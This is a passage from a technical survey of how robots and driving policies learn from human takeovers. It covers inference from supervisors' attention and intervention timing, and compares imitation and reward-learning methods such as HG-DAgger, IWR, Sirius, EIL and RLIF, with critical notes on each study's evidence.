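In the earlier cyclist example, a stop raised the probability that the supervisor values clearance from 50% to 89%, and no stop lowered it to 5%. That calculation assumed that the supervisor was watching. Now suppose that supervisors notice only 30% of close passes, whether or not they value clearance, and never stop the car when they haven't noticed. The chance of a stop then falls from 95% to about 29% for someone who values clearance, and from 12% to about 4% for someone who doesn't. The ratio between these chances is still 8 to 1, so stops are rarer, but a stop still raises the probability to 89%.

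Non-intervention now happens 71% of the time with a supervisor who values clearance and 96% of the time with one who doesn't. If the supervisor doesn't intervene, the probability that they value clearance is therefore 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.96), or about 43% instead of 5%.

Repeated passes add evidence if each lapse is independent of the last. After ten passes without a stop, the probability that the supervisor cares about clearance falls to about 5%, so ten silences from this supervisor are roughly as informative as one from a supervisor who always watches. But lapses usually come in stretches. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the supervisor watches the whole drive and a 70% chance that they watch a video throughout. One pass without a stop again gives 43%, but ten in a row give 47%, which is closer to the starting probability. Over ten passes, even a watching supervisor who doesn't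 care about clearance would probably have stopped the car once by mistake, so the unbroken silence mainly suggests that nobody was looking. Extra hours of quiet driving are then evidence about the supervisor's attention, and hardly any evidence about what the supervisor wants.

The 30% can also mislead if attention rises with the stakes. People may look up for a frightening pass and ignore a mildly close one. If they notice 90% of the frightening passes, silence after one of these should lower the probability to about 14%. If they notice only 10% of the mild ones, silence there should lower it only to 48%. A learner using 30% everywhere would get 43% in both cases, and would read too little into silence when the danger was obvious and too much into it when the danger was slight. (This keeps the rewards in the example fixed, to isolate the effect of attention.)

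Inference is harder when attention depends on the preference itself. Someone who worries about cyclists will probably watch them more closely than someone who doesn't. Suppose the first notices 60% of close passes and the second 20%. Attention no longer cancels out of the calculation for a stop, which now raises the probability to 96%, while silence lowers it to 31%. Both kinds of evidence are stronger than they were with the 30% figure, because people who care are more likely to notice. But to use this, the learner would need a separate attention rate for each kind of supervisor, and it can't sort supervisors into kinds without already knowing something about their preferences. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would help with part of the problem, since it can show that a driver was looking at a phone, but not whether a driver watching the road noticed how little room the cyclist had.

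## Models of when supervisors decide to take over

An attentive supervisor with time to react still has to decide whether the machine's behaviour justifies a takeover. In some models of this decision, called the gate, the supervisor judges a single action, and in others the machine's position or the last few seconds of its behaviour. The same log can support opposite conclusions depending on which model the learner assumes.

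### Comparing the machine's action with a better one

The simplest gate is a threshold. In the simulations for *RLIF*, the supervisor steps in with probability β when

Q(s, supervisor's action) − Q(s, machine's action) > δ

A supervisor with a smaller δ is more likely to correct slight faults. Suppose the supervisor values braking behind the cyclist at −1 and the close pass at −4, a gap of 3. A supervisor with δ = 2 will often step in and one with δ = 5 won't, although both dislike the pass equally. Without the value of δ, a learner can't distinguish the second supervisor from someone who doesn't mind close passes.

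This rule assumes that the supervisor knows what the machine is about to do. In MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume instead that people decide before they see the machine's action, using a mental model of how it usually behaves. The probability of an intervention is

Φ(Q(s, supervisor's action) − expected Q(s, machine's action) − c)

where c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 98% and −2 becomes 2%. Statisticians call this a probit model.

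With c = 1, three supervisors who want the same thing and are watching the same car can have different chances of intervening, depending on what they expect it to do. The chance is 98% for one who expects the close pass, 2% for one who expects the car to move out (a pass worth 0 to them), and 50% for one who thinks the two equally likely.

The learner can avoid estimating Q directly if the supervisor's actions are Boltzmann-rational, because the difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities under the supervisor's policy. MILE therefore trains two neural networks together, one for that policy and one for the mental model, to fit both the timing of the takeovers and the supervisor's actions during them. The robot then uses only the policy network.

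MILE matched or outperformed five other methods in four simulated tasks, with at most 15 episodes of data in the first round. However, the simulated supervisors followed the rule that MILE assumes, which gave it an advantage over methods that don't assume it. The test with a real robot arm and a human supervisor is better evidence. The robot had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole, and MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three trajectories each, while the imitation methods barely improved.

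Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the gate with ten people, who intervened about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than two fairly weak baselines: a rule that always predicted no intervention, and a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. The researchers set the effort cost, c, rather than measuring it, and it ranged from 3 in one simulated task to 150 in another, partly because the values had different scales. If c is too high, the learner will infer from each takeover that the machine's action was worse than the supervisor thought. The model also considers only the current state, so it can't represent a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

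Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, object that MILE uses its model of the human decision to improve a robot without establishing that people decide this way. Their alternative has no fixed rule for when people intervene. A neural network receives seven features of a robot arm's motion, such as how directly it is heading for the goal and how clearly its movement reveals where it is going. For each candidate goal, the network estimates the probability that a person would have stepped in by each moment. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of goals that make the actual moment of intervention likely. Timing helped the robot guess the person's goal from the first movement of a correction, but it added little precision once the correction was complete.

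### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

In 1994, the psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in their own skill. An operator takes over when self-confidence exceeds trust, allowing for any personal bias towards automatic or manual control. MILE's formula has a similar structure, with the expected value of the machine's action in place of trust and the value of the supervisor's own action in place of self-confidence. But people can misjudge their own skill. A nervous driver who hates close passes may still not take over because they expect to drive worse than the car.

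If trust determines whether people intervene, they should step in less as the machine proves itself. The wine-glass experiments described earlier showed this pattern, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* likewise assumes that trusting supervisors react later. But Wang and colleagues report that in their previous study, people tended to intervene earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot appeared more competent, perhaps because they expect more of a robot that looks capable. Learners therefore shouldn't be designed on the assumption that greater competence always makes supervisors more tolerant.

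### Leaving the region that looks safe

In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) model a supervisor who cares only about collisions. The supervisor imagines where the robot could still go and steps in when the robot seems about to lose its last chance of avoiding an obstacle. The states that still look safe form the supervisor's *safe set*. If the supervisor thinks the robot turns more slowly than it does, this set is smaller than the true one, and they will intervene while the robot can still avoid the obstacle.

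The function V(x) measures how far the robot would stay from the obstacle, starting from state x, if it steered as well as possible with a given maximum turning speed. In the model, the supervisor intervenes when V(x) falls to a margin μ, with some random variation. To fit the model, McPherson and colleagues try a range of maximum turning speeds. For each one, they calculate V at every state where the supervisor intervened, then use the average as μ and the spread as the variation. They keep the maximum turning speed that makes the recorded interventions most probable.

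The test had 12 participants aged 18 to 29. They first steered a simulated vehicle for a minute to learn how it moved. They then watched vehicles head towards obstacles and chose when to step in, which produced 440 interventions for fitting the model. Finally, they supervised teams of robots that detected each obstacle 80% of the time. Participants had to remove the obstacles the robots had missed, so removing one the robots had detected was a false alarm.

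| Where the robots turned away | False alarms per trial | Share of standard, predicted | Share of standard, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: edge of the true safe set | 12.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Edge of the participant's learned safe set | 7.3 | 55% | 58% |
| Edge of a set that doubled the obstacle's size | 4.7 | 29% | 37% |

The predictions came from the 440 earlier interventions, so the gate carried over fairly well to a new task. A boundary drawn at a person's average intervention point will leave about half of their interventions on either side, so the 55% is less impressive than it looks. The learned boundary also had no significant advantage over keeping the robots far from every obstacle, and it didn't significantly raise participants' trust in them.

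Many of these interventions were unnecessary even by the participants' own standards, because the robot would have avoided the obstacle. A learning algorithm that assumed participants knew how well the robot could turn would infer that they wanted it to stay farther from obstacles, and would keep that extra distance even for supervisors who had come to understand the robot better.

### Faults that add up

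A supervisor may also tolerate each small fault but object to a series of them. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* models this by adding up the cost of the machine's recent actions. The supervisor intervenes when

cost(t − w) + … + cost(t) > α

where w is the length of the window and α is the supervisor's tolerance. With a window of 30 steps, an intervention at step 35 depends on everything from step 5 onwards. One severe mistake can exceed α immediately, while a slow drift off the road takes longer. The model represents distraction and trust in the same way, as a higher α.

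Since α varies, the supervisor gives a rough estimate of it for each intervention. The method assumes that people usually know afterwards how late they were. The estimates determine which comparisons the learner can make. Suppose the supervisor took over during one stretch of driving when α was 5, and left another stretch alone when α was 3. The first stretch must have had a cost above 5 and the second a cost of at most 3, so the first was worse. If α had been 8 during the second stretch, either stretch could have been worse, so the method would not rank them.

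The researchers saw behavior consistent with this model. Some human supervisors failed to react in time, and others watched the car make a slow mistake and waited to see whether it would recover.

### What eight supervisors did

Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of eight supervisors provides the most detailed data against single-action gates. The supervisors had controlled robots remotely before, and each worked through three tasks (lifting an object, moving a can and a more precise assembly task), for a total of 24 runs. They watched two camera views while the robot was learning and could take over with a 3D mouse. The recordings cover 200,000 steps from about 2,000 attempts, and the supervisors controlled about 40,000 of those steps.

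As mentioned earlier, the robot's actions were about as good at the moment of a takeover as at other times, but its prospects had usually stopped improving or got worse. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this finding into a gate. Let V(s) be the value of a state if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. The supervisor intervenes with probability

- α, if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ
- β, otherwise.

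The best fit to the human data had k = 9 and δ = −0.158, with α at about 60% and β at about 38%. (These Greek letters have different meanings from those in the earlier models.) Although the researchers describe the rule as detecting stalled progress, the fitted threshold is negative, so a robot that merely stood still, with a progress of 0, would not cross it. The robot's prospects would have to fall by 0.158, on a scale where immediate success is worth about 1.

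They then compared three gates on human data they had held back from the fitting.

| Gate | Share of real interventions it predicted | Share of its predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over nine steps | 61% | 17.5% |
| Quality of the current action | 45% | 11% |
| Random, at the true rate | 8% | 8% |

The progress gate did best, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted didn't happen. There is also reason to doubt that people were really judging progress. According to the paper's appendix, participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If that was part of their instructions, the result partly reflects what they were told to do.

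The other is reaction delay. By the time a supervisor responds to a single bad action, the robot's chances of success will have fallen and its current action may be good, which matches the data. A fairer test would compare the progress gate with one that checks for a bad action several steps before each takeover.

The corrections were poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that the task would take, on average, 3.16 times as long after a human action during a takeover as after the best available action. For actions in ordinary demonstrations, the average was 1.91 times as long. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from completing the task than when they stepped in. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of cases, so even the cautious assumption that a correction improves on the robot's action was often false. These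 figures depend on a value function the researchers trained themselves. Some of the gap also reflects different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

The study also used the gates to simulate supervisors for testing learning algorithms. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two tasks, making 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. Simulated supervisors with the progress gate produced the same ranking. Simulated supervisors that judged single actions favoured an algorithm that imitates corrections, and those that intervened at random favoured a different one. The choice of gate can therefore change which algorithm looks best. But matching the ranking of six algorithms is limited evidence when that ranking comes from only four people, because two algorithms with similar success rates could easily have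 swapped places if other people had taken part. The top-ranked algorithm, which rewards the robot for steps under human control, was also the researchers' own.

### One takeover, two rewards

A hypothetical log shows how much the gate, the rule for when a supervisor takes over, matters to a learner. A car follows a cyclist too closely for eight seconds. In the eighth second it also brakes hard, and the supervisor takes over. The learner assigns a 50% probability to the hypothesis that the supervisor dislikes hard braking, with a penalty of 2 each time, and 50% to the hypothesis that they dislike close following, with a penalty of 0.4 per second.

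| | Dislikes hard braking | Dislikes close following |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the eighth second | 2 | 0.4 |
| Total cost after seven seconds | 0 | 2.8 |
| Total cost after eight seconds | 2 | 3.2 |
| Threshold gate: act if one second costs more than 1 | Takes over | Does nothing |
| Accumulation gate: act if the total exceeds 3 | Does nothing | Takes over |

Suppose that supervisors have a 90% chance of intervening in any second when their gate's condition holds, and a 5% chance when it doesn't. Under both hypotheses, neither gate's condition holds in the first seven seconds, so the quiet period doesn't affect the comparison. With the threshold gate, the takeover raises the probability that the supervisor dislikes hard braking to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. With the accumulation gate, the same calculation gives a probability of about 95% that the supervisor dislikes close following.

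The first learner would still follow cyclists closely but brake more gently, while the second would keep its distance but might still brake hard. Further takeovers of the same kind would strengthen each learner's conclusion. A log that shows the two faults separately would help, such as one with eight seconds of close following without hard braking. The supervisor's corrective action could also help, for example if they dropped back ten metres and stayed there.

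### Predicting when people will step in

With enough data, a designer could train a model to predict interventions without choosing a formula. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, using software agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with an agent, ten set by the researchers and ten they chose themselves. They could pause the agent or take over at any step.

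Participants stepped in to correct errors, to enforce preferences, and to help with pages that the agent couldn't operate, such as those with captchas. Takeovers to help with such pages reveal little about what the person wants. Participants stated some preferences only during the task. For instance, people who asked for toothpaste often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing one.

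The researchers sorted the participants into four styles. Hands-off users rarely stepped in, and hands-on users did so often. Collaborative users made brief corrections and handed control back, while takeover users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. These styles are tentative, because the study had only 20 participants and the algorithm was set to find four groups, but they suggest that a single gate won't suit every user. The researchers left the hands-off group out of the prediction test because its data contained no interventions.

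Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models to predict whether the user would intervene at each step. They report an improvement of 61.4–63.4%, measured in percentage points over the same models before fine-tuning. The better model was right on 85.3% of steps, up from 23.9%. But always predicting "no intervention" would also be right on 85.3% of steps, because people intervened on only about one in seven.

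A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of interventions predicted with the share of predicted interventions that happened. The better model scored 0.302, compared with 0.257 for a rule that predicted an intervention at every step. On a separate score for timing, it got 0.303, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a general model without this training, got 0.293. The test set had only 251 steps and about 37 interventions, so a few different predictions could have put Claude ahead on timing. The paper also reports 1,476 human steps in the dataset, but its averages per task imply about 500.

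Guo and colleagues used the predictions in an agent that asks for help only when it predicts an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original group rated the earlier version. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

### Fixing the gate by instruction

Instead of inferring the gate, a designer can tell supervisors when to intervene. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, did this for a simulated robot that fits prefabricated windows into wall openings with 2 mm to spare on each side. Their protocol lists the cues for a takeover:

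- the visible gap around the window disappears
- insertion stalls, or contact continues without progress
- uneven contact suggests that the window is wedging
- the suction grip becomes unstable
- the robot repeatedly tries to reinsert the window.

Under the protocol, the operator does not take over to correct mildly suboptimal behavior. After three hours of training, including 12–15 minutes of human control, the robot seated the window every time in the simulated tests. One operator provided all the demonstrations and takeovers, so the result doesn't show how consistently different installers would apply the same list.

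A written protocol for when to take over makes periods without a takeover easier to interpret. If the installer follows the protocol, the absence of a takeover means that they saw none of the listed cues. It doesn't mean that they approved, because the protocol tells them to leave a clumsy but recoverable approach alone. The installer judges the cues from the same camera images and robot readings that the policy receives, so a reviewer could search the recordings for cues that weren't followed by a takeover and measure how often the installer missed them.

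As a result, weaker preferences never enter the log. An installer who would like the robot to approach the opening more smoothly cannot express this through takeovers. Jin and colleagues also allow a second type of takeover, the coverage intervention, in which the installer occasionally steps in under low-risk conditions, such as a slight misalignment near the opening, to record recoveries that the robot would rarely discover alone. These takeovers provide the researchers with training data, so anyone inferring preferences from the log would have to identify and exclude them.

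## Learning by imitating takeovers

An installer who steps in only to record a recovery expects the robot to copy it. Many systems that learn from takeovers add the human's actions to the demonstrations and train the policy to imitate both. They differ in how much they use the rest of the log, which covers the time the machine was in control.

### Copying only the corrections

HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, uses the least of the log. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, start with a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations and let it drive until the supervisor takes the wheel. The supervisor steers back to safety and returns control. Only the steps under human control join the training data. The next policy then trains on everything collected so far, typically by minimising the average of

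‖π(s) − a‖²

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and a is the human's.

Kelly and colleagues also use the timing of takeovers to estimate which states are risky for the policy. The policy is an ensemble of neural networks, and its "doubt" is high when the networks disagree about steering and speed. They record the doubt at every takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values, because those takeovers came from policies most like the finished one. In simulation, the finished policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below the threshold and 7.5 when it started in states above it.

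But doubt measures disagreement among networks, not a supervisor's disapproval. If every network would pass a cyclist too closely, the doubt will be low. The threshold is also an average, so some of the takeovers used to compute it happened in states that it classes as safe.

In the driving tests, human experts taught a car to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. HG-DAgger, DAgger and plain cloning all started from the same 10,000 steps of demonstration, and each then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily in simulation. Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles in five layouts. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The researchers warn that this was too little driving to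 be statistically convincing.

### Keeping the machine's own steps

HG-DAgger discards the steps that the policy handled itself. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) argues that this lets the policy change too much between rounds. Without examples of its earlier behaviour, a retrained policy may act differently in situations it used to handle well, reach unfamiliar states and make new mistakes there.

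Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps both kinds of step and draws equal numbers of each in training. It minimises

‖π(s_H) − a_H‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

where H marks a step under human control and R a step under the robot's. If the robot made 900 of 1,000 steps, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step. The robot's steps hold the policy near its previous behaviour, and the extra weight makes it concentrate on the difficult parts of the task, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, where people tend to take over.

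Mandlekar and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that people controlled by moving a smartphone. One person supervised the task of threading a rod through a ring, and three supervised the coffee machine task. Each started with 30 demonstrations. The methods in the table then received about the same amount of additional human control.

| Training data | Success at threading | Success with coffee machine |
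|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Plus further full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Plus corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Plus corrections and robot steps, unweighted | 74.7% | – |
| Plus corrections and robot steps, weighted (IWR) | 87.3% | 87.5% |

To check whether IWR did better only because it had collected better data, the researchers also trained it on the logs from HG-DAgger's runs. It reached 87.3% and 85.6%, so most of the gain came from how it used the logs. Keeping the robot's steps wasn't enough without the weighting, at least for threading. These percentages are averages of the best result from each of three training runs, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in use.

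IWR also imitates the robot's steps just before a takeover, which are probably the ones the supervisor disliked.

### Leaving out the seconds before a takeover

Sirius, a system described by Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, removes those steps. It sorts the log into four classes: demonstrations, ordinary robot steps, human steps during takeovers, and robot steps shortly before a takeover. Each step in class c then gets the weight

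w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the class's share of the log and P*(c) is the share the designer wants it to have in training. The policy maximises the weighted average of log π(a | s), the log-probability it gives to the recorded action. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for takeovers and zero for the steps before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot steps make up the rest.

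An invented log shows how the three methods differ. The weights in the table average 1 over the whole log.

| Part of the log | Share of steps | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 2.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary robot steps | 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Robot steps just before a takeover | 5% | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Human steps during a takeover | 15% | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

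"Just before" means the last 15 steps, or about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time in the study. With a slower operator, some bad steps would fall outside the window and Sirius would imitate them.

One person supervised each task. Two tasks were simulated and two used a real arm, which inserted gears and packed coffee pods. Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with IWR, plain cloning and a reinforcement-learning method that received rewards based on the takeovers. They reported that after three rounds, Sirius beat the best earlier methods' success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. Success fell when they removed any of the special weights or when takeovers made up more or less than half of the training data. The real-arm results come from a single training run per method with 32 trials each.

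The researchers also tested which parts of a growing log to delete. In one simulated task, they kept only 500 of more than 3,000 trajectories, deleting those with the fewest takeovers first, and the policy did at least as well as one trained on all of them. Much of the uninterrupted work was therefore redundant. But the trajectories they kept still contained stretches of robot control, so the result doesn't support HG-DAgger's practice of discarding all robot-controlled steps.

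### Turning the whole log into inequalities

Sirius gives no weight to a bad step, so the policy doesn't imitate it but doesn't learn to avoid it either. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use these steps as negative evidence. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), gives every action a score Q(s, a). Here Q is a cost, so low scores are good, unlike the action values in earlier sections. The policy always takes the action with the lowest cost. Each part of the log puts a constraint on the scores:

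- **No takeover:** Q(s, machine's action) ≤ B. The action was good enough.
- **Shortly before a takeover:** Q(s, machine's action) > B. The action wasn't good enough.
- **During a takeover:** Q(s, human's action) < Q(s, any other action). The human's action was the best available.

B is a fixed threshold, which the researchers set to 0. The last constraint only ranks actions within one state, so a correction such as late, hard braking can be the best option and still have a cost above B.

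A learner usually can't satisfy every constraint at once, so EIL turns each one into a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. The penalty is max(0, Q − B) for a good-enough step and max(0, B − Q) for a bad one. For a correction, it is the sum of max(0, Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, other action)) over the other actions. A constant λ sets how much the correction penalties count relative to the other two kinds.

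Suppose a car follows a cyclist at a safe distance, then starts a close pass, and the supervisor brakes.

| Step | Learner's current scores | Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows at 20 metres | Follow: −1 | Follow ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Starts the pass at 12 metres | Pass: −0.5 | Pass > 0 | 0.5 |
| Supervisor brakes at 11 metres | Brake: 0.4; pass: −0.5; swing wide: 0.9 | Brake is lowest | 0.9 |

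With λ = 1, the total penalty is 1.4. The learner can reduce it by raising the cost of the close pass and lowering the cost of braking. As the formulas stand, the learner could also bring the penalty to zero by giving every action a score of exactly B. An implementation would need a small margin between good and bad scores, or some other way to rule this out.

The learner updates its scores in rounds, as DAgger does. In each round, the current policy drives until the run ends or the expert takes over and steers back to acceptable driving. The learner sorts the new steps into good-enough steps, bad steps and corrections, and adds them to the earlier ones. It then finds the scores with the lowest total penalty over all the steps collected so far, and these scores give the next policy.

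Because the penalties are convex in the scores, Spencer and colleagues can prove that after N rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected penalty of at most ε + γ in the states it reaches itself. ε is the average penalty of the best single set of scores, chosen with hindsight. γ is the learner's average *regret*, meaning how much worse it did than those scores, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. If the supervisor is inconsistent, no set of scores will fit the log well, so ε will be large and the guarantee weak.

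The same argument covers learners that use only some of the penalties. If a learner uses only the first two, a supervisor with just a stop button provides enough information for the policy to learn to stay within acceptable behaviour. The policy may still fail to complete the task, since the simulated lander described earlier could stay within acceptable behaviour by never landing. HG-DAgger uses only the penalty for corrections, so its policy can learn to recover well but may do arbitrarily badly at avoiding situations that require recovery. For example, a car might brake perfectly each time it gets too close to a cyclist but never learn to keep its distance.

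### About a minute of expert control

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. In simulation, the expert was a program with its own cost function, which took over whenever the cost of the car's action exceeded a set threshold. EIL learned to match this expert in fewer steps than HG-DAgger, DAgger or cloning, in a straight corridor and at a right turn. The simulation favours EIL because the program takes over exactly as the method assumes.

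The researchers also varied the program's tolerance. An expert who took over too soon kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from, and one who waited too long gave too few corrections.

A person supervised the physical car at the right turn. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions, and how the final policy drove.

| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance from obstacles |
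|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

EIL needed a few hundred steps of human control, which took about one minute. The person also had to watch the car drive itself for the other 809 steps, about two and a half minutes at the same rate. The result covers one corner and one supervisor, and each method started with a full demonstration.

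HG-DAgger needed fewer steps than EIL to learn to avoid collisions and kept slightly further from obstacles, so discarding the uninterrupted driving didn't make the car less safe in this test, though it did make the steering jerkier. Most of HG-DAgger's training data came from swerves away from walls, while EIL also learned from smooth stretches where the supervisor hadn't intervened.

Like Sirius, EIL marked the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, but for a different reason. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been heading for trouble for that long.

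### Correcting large pretrained policies

All four methods started from little or no data on the task. Since 2025, researchers have been using corrections to improve robot policies that have already learned broad skills from large collections of demonstrations. Because these policies start with more skills, training them only on a few corrections could erase more.

Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, pretrained a two-billion-parameter policy on a large set of robot demonstrations. The pretrained policy could not fold a cardboard box. Ten hours of demonstrations, recorded under strict instructions so that everyone folded the box in a similar way, raised its performance to 24%. Human operators then supervised the robot in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours, taking over when it struggled, and the policy got further with the task.

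In each round, 80% of the training data came from the previous round, 10% from new human corrections and 10% from the rest of the new episodes. In the second round, people controlled the robot about 15% of the time, so each human step counted nearly six times as much as a robot step from the same round. The equal split between human corrections and the rest is the same as IWR's, but applies only to the new data.

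The mixture worked better than only the corrections or only whole episodes. Allshire and colleagues give one reason unrelated to preference. They had recorded the earlier demonstrations with the robot in a cage and the corrections without one. A policy trained only on the corrections could learn to behave differently whenever the cage was missing, which made it worse. The other parts of the new episodes also had no cage, so including them made the missing cage a less useful cue.

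Another way to protect a pretrained policy is to leave it unchanged. *FlowDAgger* (2026) uses human corrections to steer a policy through its latent space, the internal representation from which it generates actions. Average success on eight tasks with real robots rose from 48% to 77%, using 5 to 20 episodes of corrections per task. Retraining the whole model raised it to 65%. *FlowDAgger* did better than retraining on six tasks, tied on one and did slightly worse on another, with 30 trials for each.

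These studies don't show whether corrections teach a pretrained policy more than the same amount of ordinary demonstration. *DreamVLA* (2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid robot, with a program as the expert. Three rounds of corrections raised success on four tasks from 0%, 51%, 59% and 0% to 54%, 60%, 69% and 18%. A policy trained on the same total number of trajectories, but without corrections, reached 0%, 54%, 57% and 0%. Corrections helped most on the two tasks that the robot could not do at first. The test doesn't show how well a tired or inconsistent person would have done in the program's place.

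*Recova* (2026) reports that training on takeovers by human supervisors raised a robot's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. In one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. The robot also completed more episodes on its own, rising from one of eight to six of seven, so inattentive supervisors probably don't explain the drop in takeovers.

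The learning rule can stay the same even if a person no longer decides when to step in. In *Reward-DAgger* (2026), a model that estimates task progress triggers the takeover, and the expert controls the robot for the rest of the episode. The training data is 70% corrections and 30% demonstrations. The expert's actions may still be worth copying, but the timing of the takeovers reflects the model's predictions rather than what the expert disliked.

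### Whether the correction is worth copying

All of these methods train the policy towards the human's action, even though the takeovers described in the previous section often left the robot worse off. Imitation can still work with some bad corrections if the good ones outnumber them. It has more trouble when people correct the same fault in different ways. Suppose half the supervisors swing out two metres around a cyclist and the other half stay behind without moving out. A policy that outputs a single action and is trained to minimise squared error will move out one metre, which neither group wanted.

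Teegavarapu and colleagues found a related mismatch in their data. In the same states, the robot's final policy tended to choose different actions from the supervisors, and those actions had higher estimated values, although the policy and the supervisors both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. They therefore use corrections mainly to guide the robot's exploration. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a reward bonus for steps under human control and a term for imitating those steps. It keeps the bonus out of the value estimates for earlier states, so the robot has no incentive to provoke takeovers. The bonus matters less as people step in less, and the robot can settle on a method its supervisors never showed it. In tests with simulated and real robots, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

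Other researchers try to separate the good parts of a takeover from the bad. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) estimates progress during each intervention trajectory to find its poor segments, then lowers their inflated values. On a real insertion task, the robot reached 90% success after 30 minutes of training, compared with 60% without this correction. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality. It cites earlier work on robot hands, in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the hand jump, a fault of the control equipment that a policy could copy.

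The start of the correction can also be poor because the supervisor reacted late. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) avoids this by separating the decision to intervene from the correction. A person reviews failed episodes and marks the first step that led to the failure, and an expert then takes over from that state. This requires restoring the state exactly, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road. Reviewing only failures also misses episodes in which the robot succeeded in a way people disliked.

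A learner could also infer a set of acceptable actions from each correction instead of copying the exact action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) proposes this because a policy trained to reproduce noisy corrections exactly can overfit to each one. If a supervisor brakes behind a cyclist, the set might include braking a little harder or softer.

Even a perfect correction doesn't show what the supervisor cared about. A driver who brakes behind a cyclist may have wanted more room, a lower speed or a longer view of the road ahead. *OopsieRecover* (2026) argues that because of this ambiguity, copying corrections as pairs of states and actions works only if the learner has enough corrections from similar states. In its method, the person also describes the correction in words. A model trained on images and language proposes explanations that fit both the description and the movement, and the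 system turns them into cost functions that steer the robot in new situations.

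## Learning reward and preference from takeovers

A learner can copy a correction, or it can use the correction to estimate how good different actions and situations are and then search for behaviour that scores well. The second approach may find behaviour that the supervisor never demonstrated or could not have performed.

One early method learned only which actions to forbid. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person spent about four hours watching a program learn to play Atari games and blocking actions that would lead to a catastrophe. A classifier trained to imitate those decisions then took over the blocking. It prevented all catastrophes when they were simple to recognise, but only some when they were more complex, because the program came across situations that the classifier misjudged. A program searching for reward keeps trying whatever the classifier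 allows, so it tends to find such mistakes. The researchers also estimated that harder environments would need an impractical amount of human labour. Even a perfect classifier would not rank the allowed actions.

### A penalty for the action before a takeover

*RLIF* turns the decision to intervene into a reward. The machine's last action before an intervention gets −1, and every other action gets 0. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on the whole log, including the stretches without interventions, to minimize interventions.

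Treating an intervention as a penalty requires neither a task reward nor good corrections. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a crash, a policy trained to avoid the penalty can learn to stay out of the situation instead of copying the late braking.

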